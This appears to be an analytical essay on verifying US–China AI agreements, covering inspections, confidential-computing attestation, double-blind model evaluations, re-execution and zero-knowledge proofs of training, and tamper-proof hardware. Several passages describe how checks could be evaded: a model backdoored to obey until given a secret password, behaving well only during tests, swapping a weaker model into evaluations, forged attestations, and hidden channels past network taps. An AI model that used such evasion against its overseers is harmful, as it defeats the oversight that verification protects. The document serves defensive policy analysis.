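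The most obvious objection is that inspectors would learn a rival's secrets. In the AI Frontiers essay, Choussat and Khoja reply that states can already steal most of these secrets. Employees move between companies and discuss breakthroughs on internal chat systems, and governments can bribe staff or hack networks. They think even a company that fixed the obvious problems would be very hard to protect from a determined state.

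This reply is strongest if security is that poor. But a spy might get only part of a system and be unsure whether it was genuine, whereas an inspector would have a legal right to all of it and could ask an engineer to explain it. The country with the better technology would also reveal more. MIRI's draft agreement favors inspections, but it lists leaked information and the loss of America's lead among its own drawbacks. A government that feared an AI catastrophe might accept these drawbacks, but one that was mainly worried about a rival's army probably wouldn't.

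Inspectors also can't read the logs of a company or cluster they don't know about. Choussat and Khoja would use the stocktake to look for these, by comparing chip makers' records with the declared projects and then checking satellite images and electricity use. That would make a very large secret project difficult, but small and scattered sites would remain a problem. Baker and colleagues expect inspectors to struggle as developers get better at spreading training over many smaller clusters.

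Research that uses little computation is a further problem. Someone with a few dozen chips could discover a more efficient way to train models, which would make every hidden cluster more dangerous. Choussat and Khoja suggest that inspectors start with the jobs that use the most computing power and ask whether they are for forbidden research. This is a sensible way to save time, but inspectors would examine small experiments last.

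MIRI's draft agreement goes further by restricting the research itself. Inspectors would interview the people capable of doing it, who probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands. They would also examine the medium-sized training runs that the agreement still allows. If one used an unfamiliar method, somebody must have done the forbidden research. This check doesn't require inspectors to be present at the discovery, but it would fail if a state kept the method secret until it was ready to leave the agreement.

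Finally, a government might refuse to let inspectors in, or might classify its most advanced project and admit them everywhere else. Choussat and Khoja reply that the other side could still slow that government down with export controls, sabotage of key suppliers or cyberattacks on training runs. A refusal would also be informative, as it is when a country keeps nuclear inspectors out of a site. But the attacker would not learn from sabotage whether the other side was complying, and Choussat and Khoja warn that retaliatory sabotage could grow into a wider conflict. If either government refuses inspectors, the plan relies on coercion and no longer verifies an agreement.

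### Which promises could these methods support?

The easiest promise to check is that a declared data centre is switched off. *How to Catch a GPU* treats a shutdown as the last resort when other monitoring leaves doubts, because an operator can cut the power to a whole building from one point. Inspectors can also confirm how many chips each declared site holds. Two governments could use these methods to verify a quick freeze on the growth of their declared data centres, if both admitted inspectors.

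Inspectors could probably also verify that nobody was carrying out a very large training run at a declared site. Scher and Thiergart consider it difficult to identify what chips are doing when a state is trying to disguise it. This difficulty matters less if the links between groups of chips are limited, because a run that would take a hundred times longer is hardly worth disguising. To avoid that slowdown, a state would have to defeat the limits at many groups of chips for weeks or months, with inspectors and cameras on site and hundreds of employees who might notice.

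A promise that there is no forbidden run anywhere in the country is harder to verify, and how much harder depends on the FLOP limit. If the limit is 10²⁶ FLOP, a cheater would need to hide tens of thousands of chips for months, and sales records, electricity use or informants could reveal them. If the limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, 1,000 chips in an ordinary building would be enough to exceed it, and the Verifier would depend mainly on sales records and informants.

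These methods are least able to verify promises about what a developer trained a model to do. Inspectors with whole-lab access could read the training data and would notice a large collection of material on cyberattacks. But Scher and Thiergart warn that a developer could train a model to obey the rules until someone gives it a secret password, or could remove its restrictions with further training after inspectors approved it. Testing the finished model wouldn't verify the promise either, because current tests can't reliably establish how a model will behave. Confidential computing might show that the model in use is the one inspectors tested, but they would still need to work out what that model had learned.

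## How much can the confidential computing in today's chips show?

Chip makers developed confidential computing for companies that rent computers. A hospital, for example, might want to analyse patient records on a cloud provider's machines without letting the provider read them. Rival governments could use the same features to test each other's models.

### How a chip proves what it is running

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. At the factory, the manufacturer builds a unique secret number into each processor. The chip uses this number to derive a private key for signing messages and a public key that anyone can use to check the signatures. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for each public key, so an outsider can tell that a signature came from a genuine chip.

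When the machine starts, it takes a fingerprint of each layer of its software, from the basic start-up code to the application, before running that layer. The fingerprint is a short string of characters calculated from the whole file, so changing even one character of the file changes the fingerprint. The chip puts all the fingerprints in a report, called the attestation, and signs it.

The Verifier first checks that the signature belongs to a genuine chip. The report must also include a random number that the Verifier has just sent, which rules out an old report. Finally, each fingerprint must match the one on a list of approved software. The Verifier sends secret data only after all three checks pass, over an encrypted connection tied to that machine. The processor encrypts whatever the program holds in main memory, using a key that it destroys at shutdown.

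A matching fingerprint is only useful if the Verifier knows what the software does. Engineers can publish the source code and make sure it always compiles into exactly the same file. Chinese and American engineers could then each compile it and compare fingerprints, without trusting each other or a central service. They can't do this for the processor's lowest layers of software, because the manufacturer keeps that code secret.

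Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud provider could break these guarantees only by colluding with the chip's manufacturer. That should reassure a hospital more than it reassures China, because NVIDIA, Intel and AMD are all American companies that the US government could pressure. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems with relying on features built into chips.

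### Which chips support it, and how many at once?

NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell chips can use confidential computing only alongside a main processor with similar features, such as a recent one from Intel or AMD. Google Cloud uses Blackwell chips with Intel processors to protect Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests from Apple's customers. Other AI chips are further behind. Because not all AI chips fully support confidential computing, Anthropic has explored a workaround in which a small trusted program loads and runs the model.

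Confidential computing already works on several chips in one server. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same jobs on a server of eight B200 chips with the protection on and off. With well-configured software, answering users' questions was about 1 to 3% slower with it on. Training usually took 10 to 13% longer, and 24% longer in a lower-precision number format. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) measured much larger losses with standard software, 13 to 27% when answering questions on newer B300 chips and similar hardware, though changing one setting recovered more than half of the loss in one common type of job.

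These figures come from companies that sell confidential computing, and Asad and Grunseid didn't test whether the protection was secure. But even a loss of 27% wouldn't matter much for an occasional test of a model.

Large training runs are harder because they use thousands of chips in many servers. Confidential mode blocks the direct route between AI chips in different servers, so the data has to go through the main processors. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure how much this would slow a job. A future standard could let the data bypass those processors, but it depends on hardware and software that weren't yet available for the machines they tested.

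Yin and Wang also found a gap within a single server. The owner controls the software that directs traffic between the server's B300 chips, and the attestation doesn't cover this software. The chips encrypt the traffic, but a Verifier has to trust the owner about where it goes, and under a treaty the owner may be the party the Verifier suspects.

### Testing a rival's model

Suppose Chinese evaluators want to know whether an American company's model would help someone make a biological weapon. The company won't give them the weights. The evaluators don't want to reveal their questions, because the questions could contain dangerous knowledge and the company could train the model to pass.

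In the procedure Trask and colleagues describe, one side starts a protected machine, and both check its attestation. The company then uploads the weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluators upload their questions and scoring code. Each side reviews the other's code, and nothing runs until both approve. The machine then runs the test, releases only the agreed results (such as the share of questions that drew a dangerous answer), and shuts down. The side that started the machine can switch it off early but has no other special power over it.

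The code itself may contain trade secrets. Trask and colleagues would let each side black out parts of its code, as long as software confirmed that the hidden parts used only functions from an approved list, none of which could send data out of the machine. The evaluators wouldn't learn how the hidden code worked, but they would know it couldn't copy their questions to the company.

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried an early version in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the trial used one H100 in Microsoft's cloud. GPT-2, a small model OpenAI released in 2019, stood in for Anthropic's secret models, and five entries from a biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret tests. Agreeing on the computation and running it took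 28 minutes, with everyone on the same call. Moving the data, running the test and returning the results took only 71 seconds of that.

The pilot showed that two organisations could jointly approve a computation and run it in a protected machine. Both the model and the data were public, so it didn't show that either organisation would trust the machine with real secrets. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the pilot did not reach this central milestone.

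In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a later test that used real secrets, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). AVERI, an AI auditing research institute, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, on a single H100 in Google's cloud. The test questions covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and no model had processed them before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the same model with its own private questions. The evaluators couldn't see the weights, and Google couldn't see the questions.

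The protection still depended heavily on Google. Gemini used some proprietary code that would have taken too much work to replace, so AVERI agreed to run the test without inspecting all of it. Outsiders also couldn't reproduce each version of the operating system exactly. Google owned the model and ran the cloud, and its own service signed and checked the attestation report for the machine that was supposed to hide AVERI's questions from Google. AVERI could reasonably accept this from a willing partner, but a Chinese evaluator probably wouldn't accept it from an American company.

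Evaluators may also want to look inside a model, because it might behave well only during tests. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells protected computing, describes a demonstration by the policy group Pour Demain in which evaluators could record and steer a model's internal activity. This required 33 to 38% more computing, which should be acceptable for an occasional test.

### What an attestation leaves open

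An attestation covers only one machine and the software that machine measured. If eight of a data centre's 100,000 AI chips produce perfect attestations while evaluators test a model, the other 99,992 could still be training a forbidden model.

A Verifier could demand regular attestations from every chip in the inventory and treat any missing attestation as suspicious. The operator would then have to run the whole site in confidential mode with approved software. Even this wouldn't reveal undeclared chips or what the declared chips had done before the checks began. Baker and colleagues hope that chips will eventually keep a secure record of their work for confidential analysis. But first, researchers need a way to identify the code and model a chip is using even when its operator tries to disguise them.

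The tested model might also differ from the one the public uses. MIRI's *Summary* of its verification research warns that a developer could sneak a weaker model into the test, and suggests requiring the test to use the same code and weights as training or deployment. A Verifier could check this by comparing fingerprints of the weights, but only if the machines serving the public also produce attestations. Even a harmless update would change the model's fingerprint, so the two sides would need a rule about which updates require a new test.

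The approved code might not do what its reviewers think. Trask and colleagues give the example of a machine that still allows remote logins. An administrator could log in and change the program after the Verifier had received a valid attestation. Careful reviewers would catch this flaw, but they might miss a subtler one, especially if the other side had put it there on purpose.

### Are the chips secure enough for a first agreement?

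In *AI Verification*, an article for Lawfare, Harack (2026) writes that confidential computing is "probably enough to get us started with verification". He also thinks the approach in OpenMined's 2024 pilot could be applied at scale today. MIRI was more cautious in March 2026, judging that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states. It wants research on secure evaluations to begin well before governments need them.

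The two positions are closer than they sound. Harack limits his claim to work of low or medium sensitivity, such as commercial models. He notes that industry didn't design confidential computing to resist great powers, and that it might be foolish to bet against the United States or China if either tried hard to break it. He is mostly thinking of companies that want to earn the trust of regulators and customers, while MIRI is considering a treaty that one of the parties may be trying to evade.

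Harack's claim about scale goes beyond the evidence. The 2024 pilot used one chip and public data, and the pilot Google announced four months after his article also used one chip. Trask and colleagues describe protected clusters of many servers as their next step.

Researchers with physical access to the hardware have already defeated protections of this kind. A state has that access to every machine on its territory, and far more money and time than most researchers. If it obtained a chip's private key, it could sign false reports about what the chip was running. MIRI points out that current chips aren't designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from doing this.

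So how secure the chips need to be depends on what a false report would allow. If a state used one to get a single commercial model through a safety test, the result could be serious, but evaluators might still notice the danger after the model's release. If a treaty relied on attestations to rule out secret training, a state that learned to forge them could build a much more powerful model while appearing to comply. Harack's claim is reasonable for the safety test, but MIRI's doubts should outweigh it for the ban on secret training.

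### Guards, cameras and shared sites

If physical access is the main weakness, the two sides can guard the hardware. MIRI notes that inspectors could almost immediately examine chips for tampering and install cameras. Doing this for every AI chip in a country would be a huge task, but a test like AVERI's needs only one server. Baker and colleagues suggest building small clusters that both sides secure together, and Harack proposes a neutral data centre under joint oversight.

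A first agreement could use a single locked room with guards from both countries. Neither government would want the other to supply the server, so they could buy several from an ordinary dealer and choose one at random. They could destroy it after the test so that nobody could study it later. China would still have to trust that the American manufacturers had not built in a weakness, and guards can't prevent software faults.

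The company would also have to bring its weights into a room its rival helps to guard. It might do this for a model it already sells, but it would probably refuse for its most advanced secret project.

The guards also couldn't tell whether the company had brought the right model. In Harack's fuller design, the company's own data centre would record fingerprints of its work as it happened, and the neutral site would later check the model and data against them. This would largely solve the problem, but only if the Verifier could trust the equipment that recorded the fingerprints, so the fuller design belongs with the slower hardware projects.

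### Which terms could it support?

The most promising term for an early deal is a commitment to test models for particular dangers before release. Each government could require its companies to run the other side's private tests on a guarded server and share the agreed results. The two sides could practise on models that are already public, where a leak would do less harm. According to Trask and colleagues, legal agreements and code review now cause more delay than the computing does. Researchers could therefore speed up a future deal by writing and reviewing the shared software in advance.

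An agreement could also require companies to serve the public only models that had passed testing. Declared data centres would run in confidential mode, and their attestations would include the fingerprint of the model in use. This would use little extra computing power on well-configured Blackwell servers, but companies whose chips don't support the feature would have to replace them or accept another check. This check would be weaker than a test on a guarded server, because the machines would remain in the company's possession.

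For now, confidential computing would help little in verifying a limit on training runs. Negotiators who wanted such a limit soon would still depend on chip counts, slow links between groups of chips, and inspectors.

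## How close are proofs of training and inference to use at full scale?

A Verifier that doesn't trust a chip's report of its own work can repeat part of the computation and compare the results, or ask the developer for a mathematical proof. These "proof-based" methods are at very different stages of development. Engineers are already piloting equipment that checks a model's answers by recomputing them, but a zero-knowledge proof of a large training run would take about two thousand years at present speeds.

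### Repeating a model's answers

Inference means using a trained model to answer requests. Suppose a company declares that a data centre runs only inference with an approved model. The site records every request and answer. The Verifier picks some at random, runs the approved model on the same requests using chips it trusts, and compares the answers. If the company had used another model, or invented the answers while its chips did something else, the answers wouldn't match.

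Honest answers don't always match either. *LLM-42* (2026) attributes this to how computers round numbers. Imagine a computer that keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. AI chips keep more digits, but the order in which they add numbers still affects the result. That order can depend on the type of chip and on how many requests the chip is handling at once.

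A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If two tokens are almost equally likely to come next, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks. *MarginGate* (2026) found that changing only the number of simultaneous requests changed between 0.3% and 1.3% of tokens this way in five fairly small models. Each token depends on the ones before it, so one change can alter the rest of the answer. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), which compares three types of NVIDIA chip, therefore records only the first difference between two answers.

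A Verifier can avoid this problem by checking one token at a time. It runs its own copy of the model on the request and the company's answer so far, compares the token the model would write next with the one the company wrote, and continues from the company's token. One changed token therefore counts as one mismatch. Because models choose tokens partly at random, both sides must start from the same random seed, the number that determines those choices.

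The Verifier still has to decide how many mismatches to accept. To set that limit, it can run the approved model on different chips and measure how often the results disagree. Suppose honest runs disagree on 1% of tokens and a forbidden substitute disagrees on 5%. In 300 tokens, the Verifier would expect 3 mismatches from an honest company and 15 from one using the substitute. If it investigated companies with more than 8 mismatches, it would wrongly suspect an honest company less than 1% of the time and miss a cheating one less than 4% of the time. Checking more tokens would reduce both errors.

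*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) tests for a subtle substitution, in which the provider stores the model's weights with only four bits each to save money. Given 300 tokens from each model, the test rated the compressed model as more suspicious than the real one over 99.9% of the time. The provider does no extra computing, because its ordinary output is the evidence. The Verifier has to repeat the computation, but only for the answers it samples.

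Engineers can also try to remove the numerical differences. vLLM and SGLang, two popular programs for running language models, now have modes that always add numbers in the same order. If the Verifier could repeat every answer exactly, it wouldn't need to tolerate any mismatches.

This would matter most against a state, which could hide messages in the mismatches that the Verifier tolerates. Developers often train models by having them attempt many tasks and rewarding the successes. Producing the attempts is inference, so a state could, for example, do it on declared chips and smuggle the results to a secret training site. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, a forum post, claims that repeating outputs could reduce the capacity of such a hidden channel to below 0.01%. It gives a rough guess that this and related measures might take around a year to introduce.

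Inference checking works in the laboratory, and pilots have begun. Karvonen and colleagues have released software that works with vLLM, and Amodo is using their method in its pilot. But the published tests mostly cover bugs and companies that cut corners. The method would reach the next stage if expert attackers with full control of a monitored rack tried to run a forbidden job and the checks detected it. The government-funded red team at Lucid Computing could attempt this soon, which makes inference checking a reasonable candidate for an early deal.

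### Repeating parts of a training run

In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed a similar check to enforce limits on training. Chips would occasionally save a copy of the weights held in their memory, and the developer would have to show which training run had produced them. Scher and Thiergart discuss this kind of re-execution in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

During the run, the developer regularly saves a checkpoint, which contains the model's weights and everything else needed to resume training. It gives the Verifier a fingerprint of each checkpoint and of the data used between checkpoints. The fingerprints reveal nothing useful about the model, but they stop the developer from changing its records later. The Verifier waits until it has the fingerprints before choosing random segments of the run to check. For each segment, it loads the starting checkpoint,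 repeats the training on the declared data, and checks whether it reaches the ending checkpoint.

If a fraction f of the segments is false and the Verifier checks n of them, its chance of catching at least one is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

The arithmetic is the same as for inspectors sampling a site's chips. If 1% of the segments are false, checking 300 gives a chance of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, of catching at least one. If only 0.1% are false, the chance falls to 26%, and the Verifier would need to check about 3,000 segments to get back to 95%.

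The number of checks doesn't depend on the length of the run, so re-execution can take a small fraction of the compute used for training. Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train the largest Llama 3.1 model. If it had divided the run into 100,000 segments, checking 300 of them would repeat 0.3% of the work. A thousand chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, could do that in a little over three days.

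Storage would be a bigger burden. The weights alone would take up 810 gigabytes per checkpoint, so 100,000 checkpoints would fill 81 petabytes. Meta could save a tenth as many, but each segment between checkpoints would then be ten times longer, and checking 300 segments would mean repeating 3% of the run.

The formula assumes that the Verifier recognises every false segment it checks. If it recognised only one in five, the 95% in the example would fall to 45%. Baker and colleagues list this as an open problem, because a developer might design code or data to evade detection by partial re-execution. The developer could also hide a change within the small numerical differences that the Verifier tolerates.

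A careful cheat would also falsify much less than 1% of the run, for example by training a model in secret and inserting the finished weights between two checkpoints of an innocent-looking run. If only one segment in 100,000 is false, 300 random checks have a 0.3% chance of finding it. The Verifier should therefore also compare neighbouring checkpoints and rerun any segment in which the model changed suspiciously fast.

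Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, built a system that fingerprints the model after every training step and repeats a random 1% of the steps. It made training a model with 2 billion weights at most 19% slower. When they secretly added, removed and replaced training data, the system caught nearly every change large enough to meaningfully affect the model's behaviour, and the detection rates closely matched the theory.

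Liu and Sharma want scientists to be able to trust each other's results, and their system is better suited to that than to verifying a treaty. The checks run on the trainer's own machines, in a scrambled program that they assume the trainer can't alter or imitate. That may be a fair assumption about a graduate student, but a government could assign a large team to break the program. Liu and Sharma also used only two AI chips for their largest model, whereas Meta used 16,384 for Llama 3.1.

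Larger runs are harder to repeat exactly because the chips also combine their results over a network. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report that making training exactly repeatable slowed it by 1.6 to 8.2% for a 7-billion-weight model on eight H100s. But for one common way of dividing a large model among chips, the available settings for exact repeatability reduced communication speed by 64 to 89%. They propose new software to fix this.

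As with tests of secret models, neither side would trust the other's computers to repeat the work, so they would need a site that both trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Cankaya proposes repeating the samples at sites with no outside network connection, so that the Verifier learns only whether they match.

The sampling method has worked in the laboratory on small models. The next milestone would be for an independent team to use a separate, smaller cluster to reproduce random segments of a training run that used thousands of chips. Red teams could then try to slip false segments past the checks. Until someone tries this at that scale, it's hard to know how much tolerance honest developers would need and how much cheating that tolerance would allow.

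### Proving a training run mathematically

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need for a trusted site, because the developer could produce it on its own computers. Garg, Goel and colleagues described such a proof in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (2023). It should show that the developer obtained a particular model by running the declared training procedure on a particular dataset, while the Verifier sees only fingerprints of the model and the data.

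A proof of a training step has to show that the model processed some data, that the computer worked out how each weight contributed to the errors, and that it adjusted the weights. Most of this is multiplication and addition, which proof systems handle fairly well. For example, a Verifier can check a sum with a billion terms by asking the developer random questions over about 30 rounds, which would almost certainly expose a false answer. But the developer has to process all the terms to respond.

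Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain why proving a computation takes so much more work than running it. AI chips are fastest with 8- or 16-bit numbers, but many proof systems use whole numbers about 256 bits long, so one multiplication becomes many. Functions such as exponentials don't reduce to simple arithmetic, so the developer has to look up each result in a table and prove that it came from there. The proof must also account for every intermediate value. For one step of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) on a model with 7 billion weights, the software allocated about 2.9 terabytes of chip memory in total. This fitted on one chip only because the software handled one layer at a time.

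Kaizen, a system from 2024, proved training steps one by one and combined the proofs into a single short one. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen took 882 seconds to prove each step for an image-recognition model with 10 million weights.

Researchers have proved training steps for models with up to 13 billion weights, more than a thousand times as many. The system they used, *VeriLoRA* (2025), covers all three parts of the step, but only for a low-compute form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. When Xia and colleagues tested it on long inputs, proving one step took 327 seconds for the 13-billion-weight model. For a 7-billion-weight model it took 253 seconds, about 11,100 times as long as the step itself. The *VeriLoRA* paper had reported a factor of only about 1,000.

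Liang and colleagues' own system also handles models with up to 13 billion weights, and they call it a "proof of training". But it proves only how well the finished model performs on questions an auditor chooses after the developer has fixed the weights, not how the developer trained the model or how much computation that took. The system could be useful for testing a secret model without a protected machine, though the developer would see the questions.

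### How far is this from a frontier model?

Llama 3.1 gives a rough idea of the gap. If each of Meta's 16,384 chips performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the run would take:

3.8 × 10²⁵ ÷ (16,384 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 5.8 million seconds, or about 67 days

If proving the run took 11,100 times as long as the run itself, the same chips would need about 2,040 years. To finish in one year, Meta would need around 33 million H100s, more than the 20.2 million leading AI chips that Epoch counted worldwide. At the lower factor of 1,000, the proof would still take 184 years. At Baker and colleagues' overhead estimate of about 500,000, it would take more than 90,000 years.

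These figures extrapolate from one small fine-tuning step to a very different job. The real gap could be larger, because VeriLoRA saves time by fingerprinting the original weights only once, whereas ordinary training changes all the weights at every step. Llama 3.1 also dates from 2024, and newer models have probably used more computation.

Better chips and software will narrow the gap, but speeding up parts of a proof system doesn't always make the whole proof much faster. Xia and colleagues describe a system that made one major operation eight times faster but the whole proof at most 1.64 times faster. They also made four improvements to another proof program, and its total time hardly changed. Even if the cost of proving halved every year, it would take more than 13 years to fall to the cost of the training run.

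Proofs of inference are closer to use at full scale than proofs of training. Xia and colleagues cite a company, Attestable, that claims to prove 53 tokens per second from a 31-billion-parameter model on a single H100. The claim comes from the company's blog and isn't peer-reviewed. If it is correct, zero-knowledge proofs could become practical for checking some answers well before they could cover training.

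Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think researchers can also avoid most of the computation needed to prove training by proving only random samples of it. They would sample within steps as well as among them, because proving whole steps would still take too much computation. If a run had a million steps and proving a step took 11,100 times as much computation as running it, proving 300 steps would take more than three times as much computation as the entire run.

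In their design, the developer fingerprints intermediate results as it trains, while network taps independently fingerprint the data passing between servers. When the Verifier picks a step, the developer runs it again on ordinary chips, then proves that the results match the fingerprints and that a random selection of the calculations is correct. This would check the rounded arithmetic that the chips actually performed. Earlier systems first convert the model to whole numbers, so they prove a slightly different computation.

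Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add 2 to 10% to the cost of training, excluding the cost of producing the proofs. They think a proof of concept could be ready in about 36 months, or around mid-2029. They have measured some components, but nobody has built the whole system, and they list 13 unsolved problems. The first version also wouldn't cover reinforcement learning, runs across several data centres, or "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their weights for each token. These are serious omissions for a treaty because developers rely on all three.

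Zero-knowledge proofs of training are therefore still experimental, and for language models they have so far covered only single training steps. A complete sampled proof of a run across many servers, with working taps, would be a major advance, but experts would then need to try to break it. Even if the 36-month estimate is right, states probably couldn't rely on the method before 2030.

### What would a perfect proof leave out?

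Suppose a developer perfectly proves that it trained a model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP, half the limit in MIRI's draft agreement. The proof would not rule out that the developer also trained a much larger model the same week, on the same chips or on others, without disclosing it.

To rule this out, the Verifier has to account for the time of every chip. A data centre with 10,000 chips provides 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Suppose the developer proves what the chips did for 6.5 million of those hours, or about 90%. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per chip, the other 700,000 hours are enough for about 10²⁴ FLOP, which is MIRI's entire limit. Under a treaty with a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, this gap would be tolerable at one site for a few months, but not at a hundred sites.

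The developer could also exaggerate how much work the declared jobs required. Xia and colleagues point out that someone can choose a large model's weights so that it gives the same outputs as a much smaller one, and the proof will still be valid. The developer could then run the small model, claim the computing time of the large one, and use the time saved for a secret project. So the Verifier needs an independent estimate of how long each job should take, as well as a proof that its results are correct.

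A Verifier may not need to identify every job. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, a paper at the ICML machine-learning conference, argues that inference has a property that frontier training necessarily lacks. It describes protocols for checking whether a data centre's work has this property without revealing the developer's secrets. If the protocols withstand attack, a Verifier could rule out frontier training at a declared site without a complete record of the site's work. The Verifier would still need to count chips to find out whether other sites exist.

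## How long would tamper-proof hardware take to build and install?

Most of the checks described so far rely on records of what the chips did, and a state that controls the recording equipment can falsify those records. Engineers could protect the records with anything from new code on existing chips to a redesigned chip. Deeper changes are usually harder for a state to defeat but take longer to reach most of the world's chips.

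### The options, from quickest to slowest

According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), each NVIDIA AI chip reportedly contains 10 to 40 small processors for jobs such as management and security, and some of these processors can read everything on the chip. New firmware, the low-level code that runs a device, could make a chip stop working unless it regularly received a licence. A regulator could then withhold the licence until the owner had accounted for the chip's recent work.

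Firmware can be installed on existing chips, but a protected chip accepts only firmware that its manufacturer has signed, so both governments would have to trust NVIDIA. Someone with physical access might also get false firmware onto a chip by disturbing its voltage at the exact moment it checks the signature, if the chip has no protection against this.

Engineers can also add a small processor to the circuit board that holds the chip, where it could fingerprint the weights that the chip loads. The fingerprints could help reveal training, which keeps changing the weights, whereas a chip that answers questions with a few models loads the same weights repeatedly. The processor would be simple enough for both governments to inspect, but they would also have to trust that the board sends it accurate data.

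Most board changes only help new servers, but some existing servers have a plug-in management module that technicians could replace with one that checks the chip's work. The module already has access to power readings, and engineers may be able to let it read the chip's memory. Because it isn't on the main data path, an attacker could feed it false readings fairly easily.

In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya (2026) proposes that each network tap record only the time, the addressing information and a fingerprint of the traffic's contents, while the operator keeps the contents themselves. Later, the Verifier chooses some of the fingerprints, and the operator supplies the matching data to a secure cluster, which compares it with the declared work.

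The cheapest place for taps is the edge of the data centre, where all its outside traffic enters and leaves. A unit of 256 H100s answering questions sends less than 1 gigabit per second, which an ordinary network card could handle. Cankaya scales this up to 200,000 chips, allows for a hundred times more traffic, and estimates that the equipment would cost about $885,000, compared with about $9.3 billion for xAI's Colossus 1, a data centre built from similar units. Much of the technology already exists. The German stock exchange, for example, uses dozens of similar devices to record trading.

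Edge taps could still miss hidden messages in the timing or formatting of ordinary traffic. Cankaya roughly estimates that 100 bits per second could get through even after countermeasures. At that rate, smuggling out the weights of the largest Llama 3.1 model would take about 2,000 years. But 100 bits per second is about 12 characters per second, which is faster than most people type, so an operator could still secretly send instructions to an AI system behind the taps.

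Taps deeper inside the data centre would make it harder to hide a job. Taps on the storage network would record which models and datasets the chips load, and would add about 0.3 to 0.5% to the data centre's cost. Taps between groups of AI chips could detect the exchange of updates during training, and would add about 0.2 to 1.5%. These taps would sample the traffic at random because there is too much to record in full.

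Traffic between AI chips is also becoming harder to tap. A simple splitter can divert some of the light from an optical fibre, but a tap on a copper cable has to read the electrical signal and send it on. NVIDIA's NVL72 racks connect 72 chips with copper. Google can connect more than 9,000 of its own chips in one group, so a frontier training run could take place within one group and send no traffic through taps between groups. Cankaya expects copper taps to need at least a year of preparation before manufacturing, as well as help from the companies that make the networking chips.

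The two governments wouldn't need to trust the same tap, because the Verifier could supply it and the operator could put its own splitter on the output to see every bit that left. However, as confidential computing spreads, the encryption keys may stay inside the chips' protected areas, and the operator may then be unable to decrypt the tapped data for the Verifier.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a more ambitious device, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. One or more AI chips sit in a sealed enclosure with a "guarantee processor" that checks their work and signs reports. If someone tampers with the enclosure, the device wipes its secret keys and can also permanently disable the chips.

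In the design that Petrie and Aarne favour, all data entering or leaving the enclosure passes through the guarantee processor. The processor can therefore monitor the traffic and, by controlling the encryption keys, determine which other chips can take part in a job. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting traffic to the wider network would take about 0.5% of an H100's computing power, and encrypting the fast links between neighbouring chips about 3%.

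Both governments would have to trust the guarantee processor. The designers could publish its design, and each side could scan randomly chosen processors to check that the factory had followed it. Another option is to install three processors from different manufacturers and accept any result that at least two of them produce.

The enclosure may be more difficult. A B200 chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, which has to escape without leaving an opening for an attacker's tools. Sealing a whole rack is easier than sealing each chip, but technicians then can't open it for repairs without breaking the seal. If interruptions were as frequent per chip as in Meta's Llama 3 training run, a rack of 72 chips would have about one a month. Not all of these would require opening the rack, but the manufacturer would probably have to include spare chips.

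Banks and governments already use sealed processors to protect secret keys. Petrie and Aarne found four on sale with the highest rating under the main US government standard, and nobody had publicly broken into them. They still think a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, though they don't know how much it would cost to break each one.

A treaty may not need chips that destroy themselves when tampered with. To verify past work, inspectors only need to be able to detect tampering with many devices, and seals and cameras could make that possible sooner. Automatic disablement matters when a state promises not to use its chips in some way in the future, because without it the state could break open the enclosures and start a forbidden run.

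A jointly trusted data centre applies the same protection to a whole building. It would analyse the taps' records and rerun samples of declared work. The chips under inspection could stay as they are, but both governments would have to trust the building and everything in it. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, worry about flaws that NVIDIA, TSMC or a memory maker might have built into its chips. They suggest limiting how much information can leave the building and staffing it with people who live on site and have little outside contact. If those precautions were enough, the site could use ordinary chips.

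The slowest option is to build the guarantee processor into the AI chip, and it would not protect chips already in use. A built-in processor could observe signals that never leave the chip, and an attacker would probably need specialist laboratory equipment to interfere with them. The manufacturer would have to do much of the work, and outsiders would find it hard to audit a design full of trade secrets. Petrie and Aarne suggest keeping the guarantee processor in a separate block with a public design.

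### How reliable are the lead times?

The table compares a practitioner's 2026 estimates, based on personal experience and conversations with semiconductor companies, with those of Scher and Thiergart.

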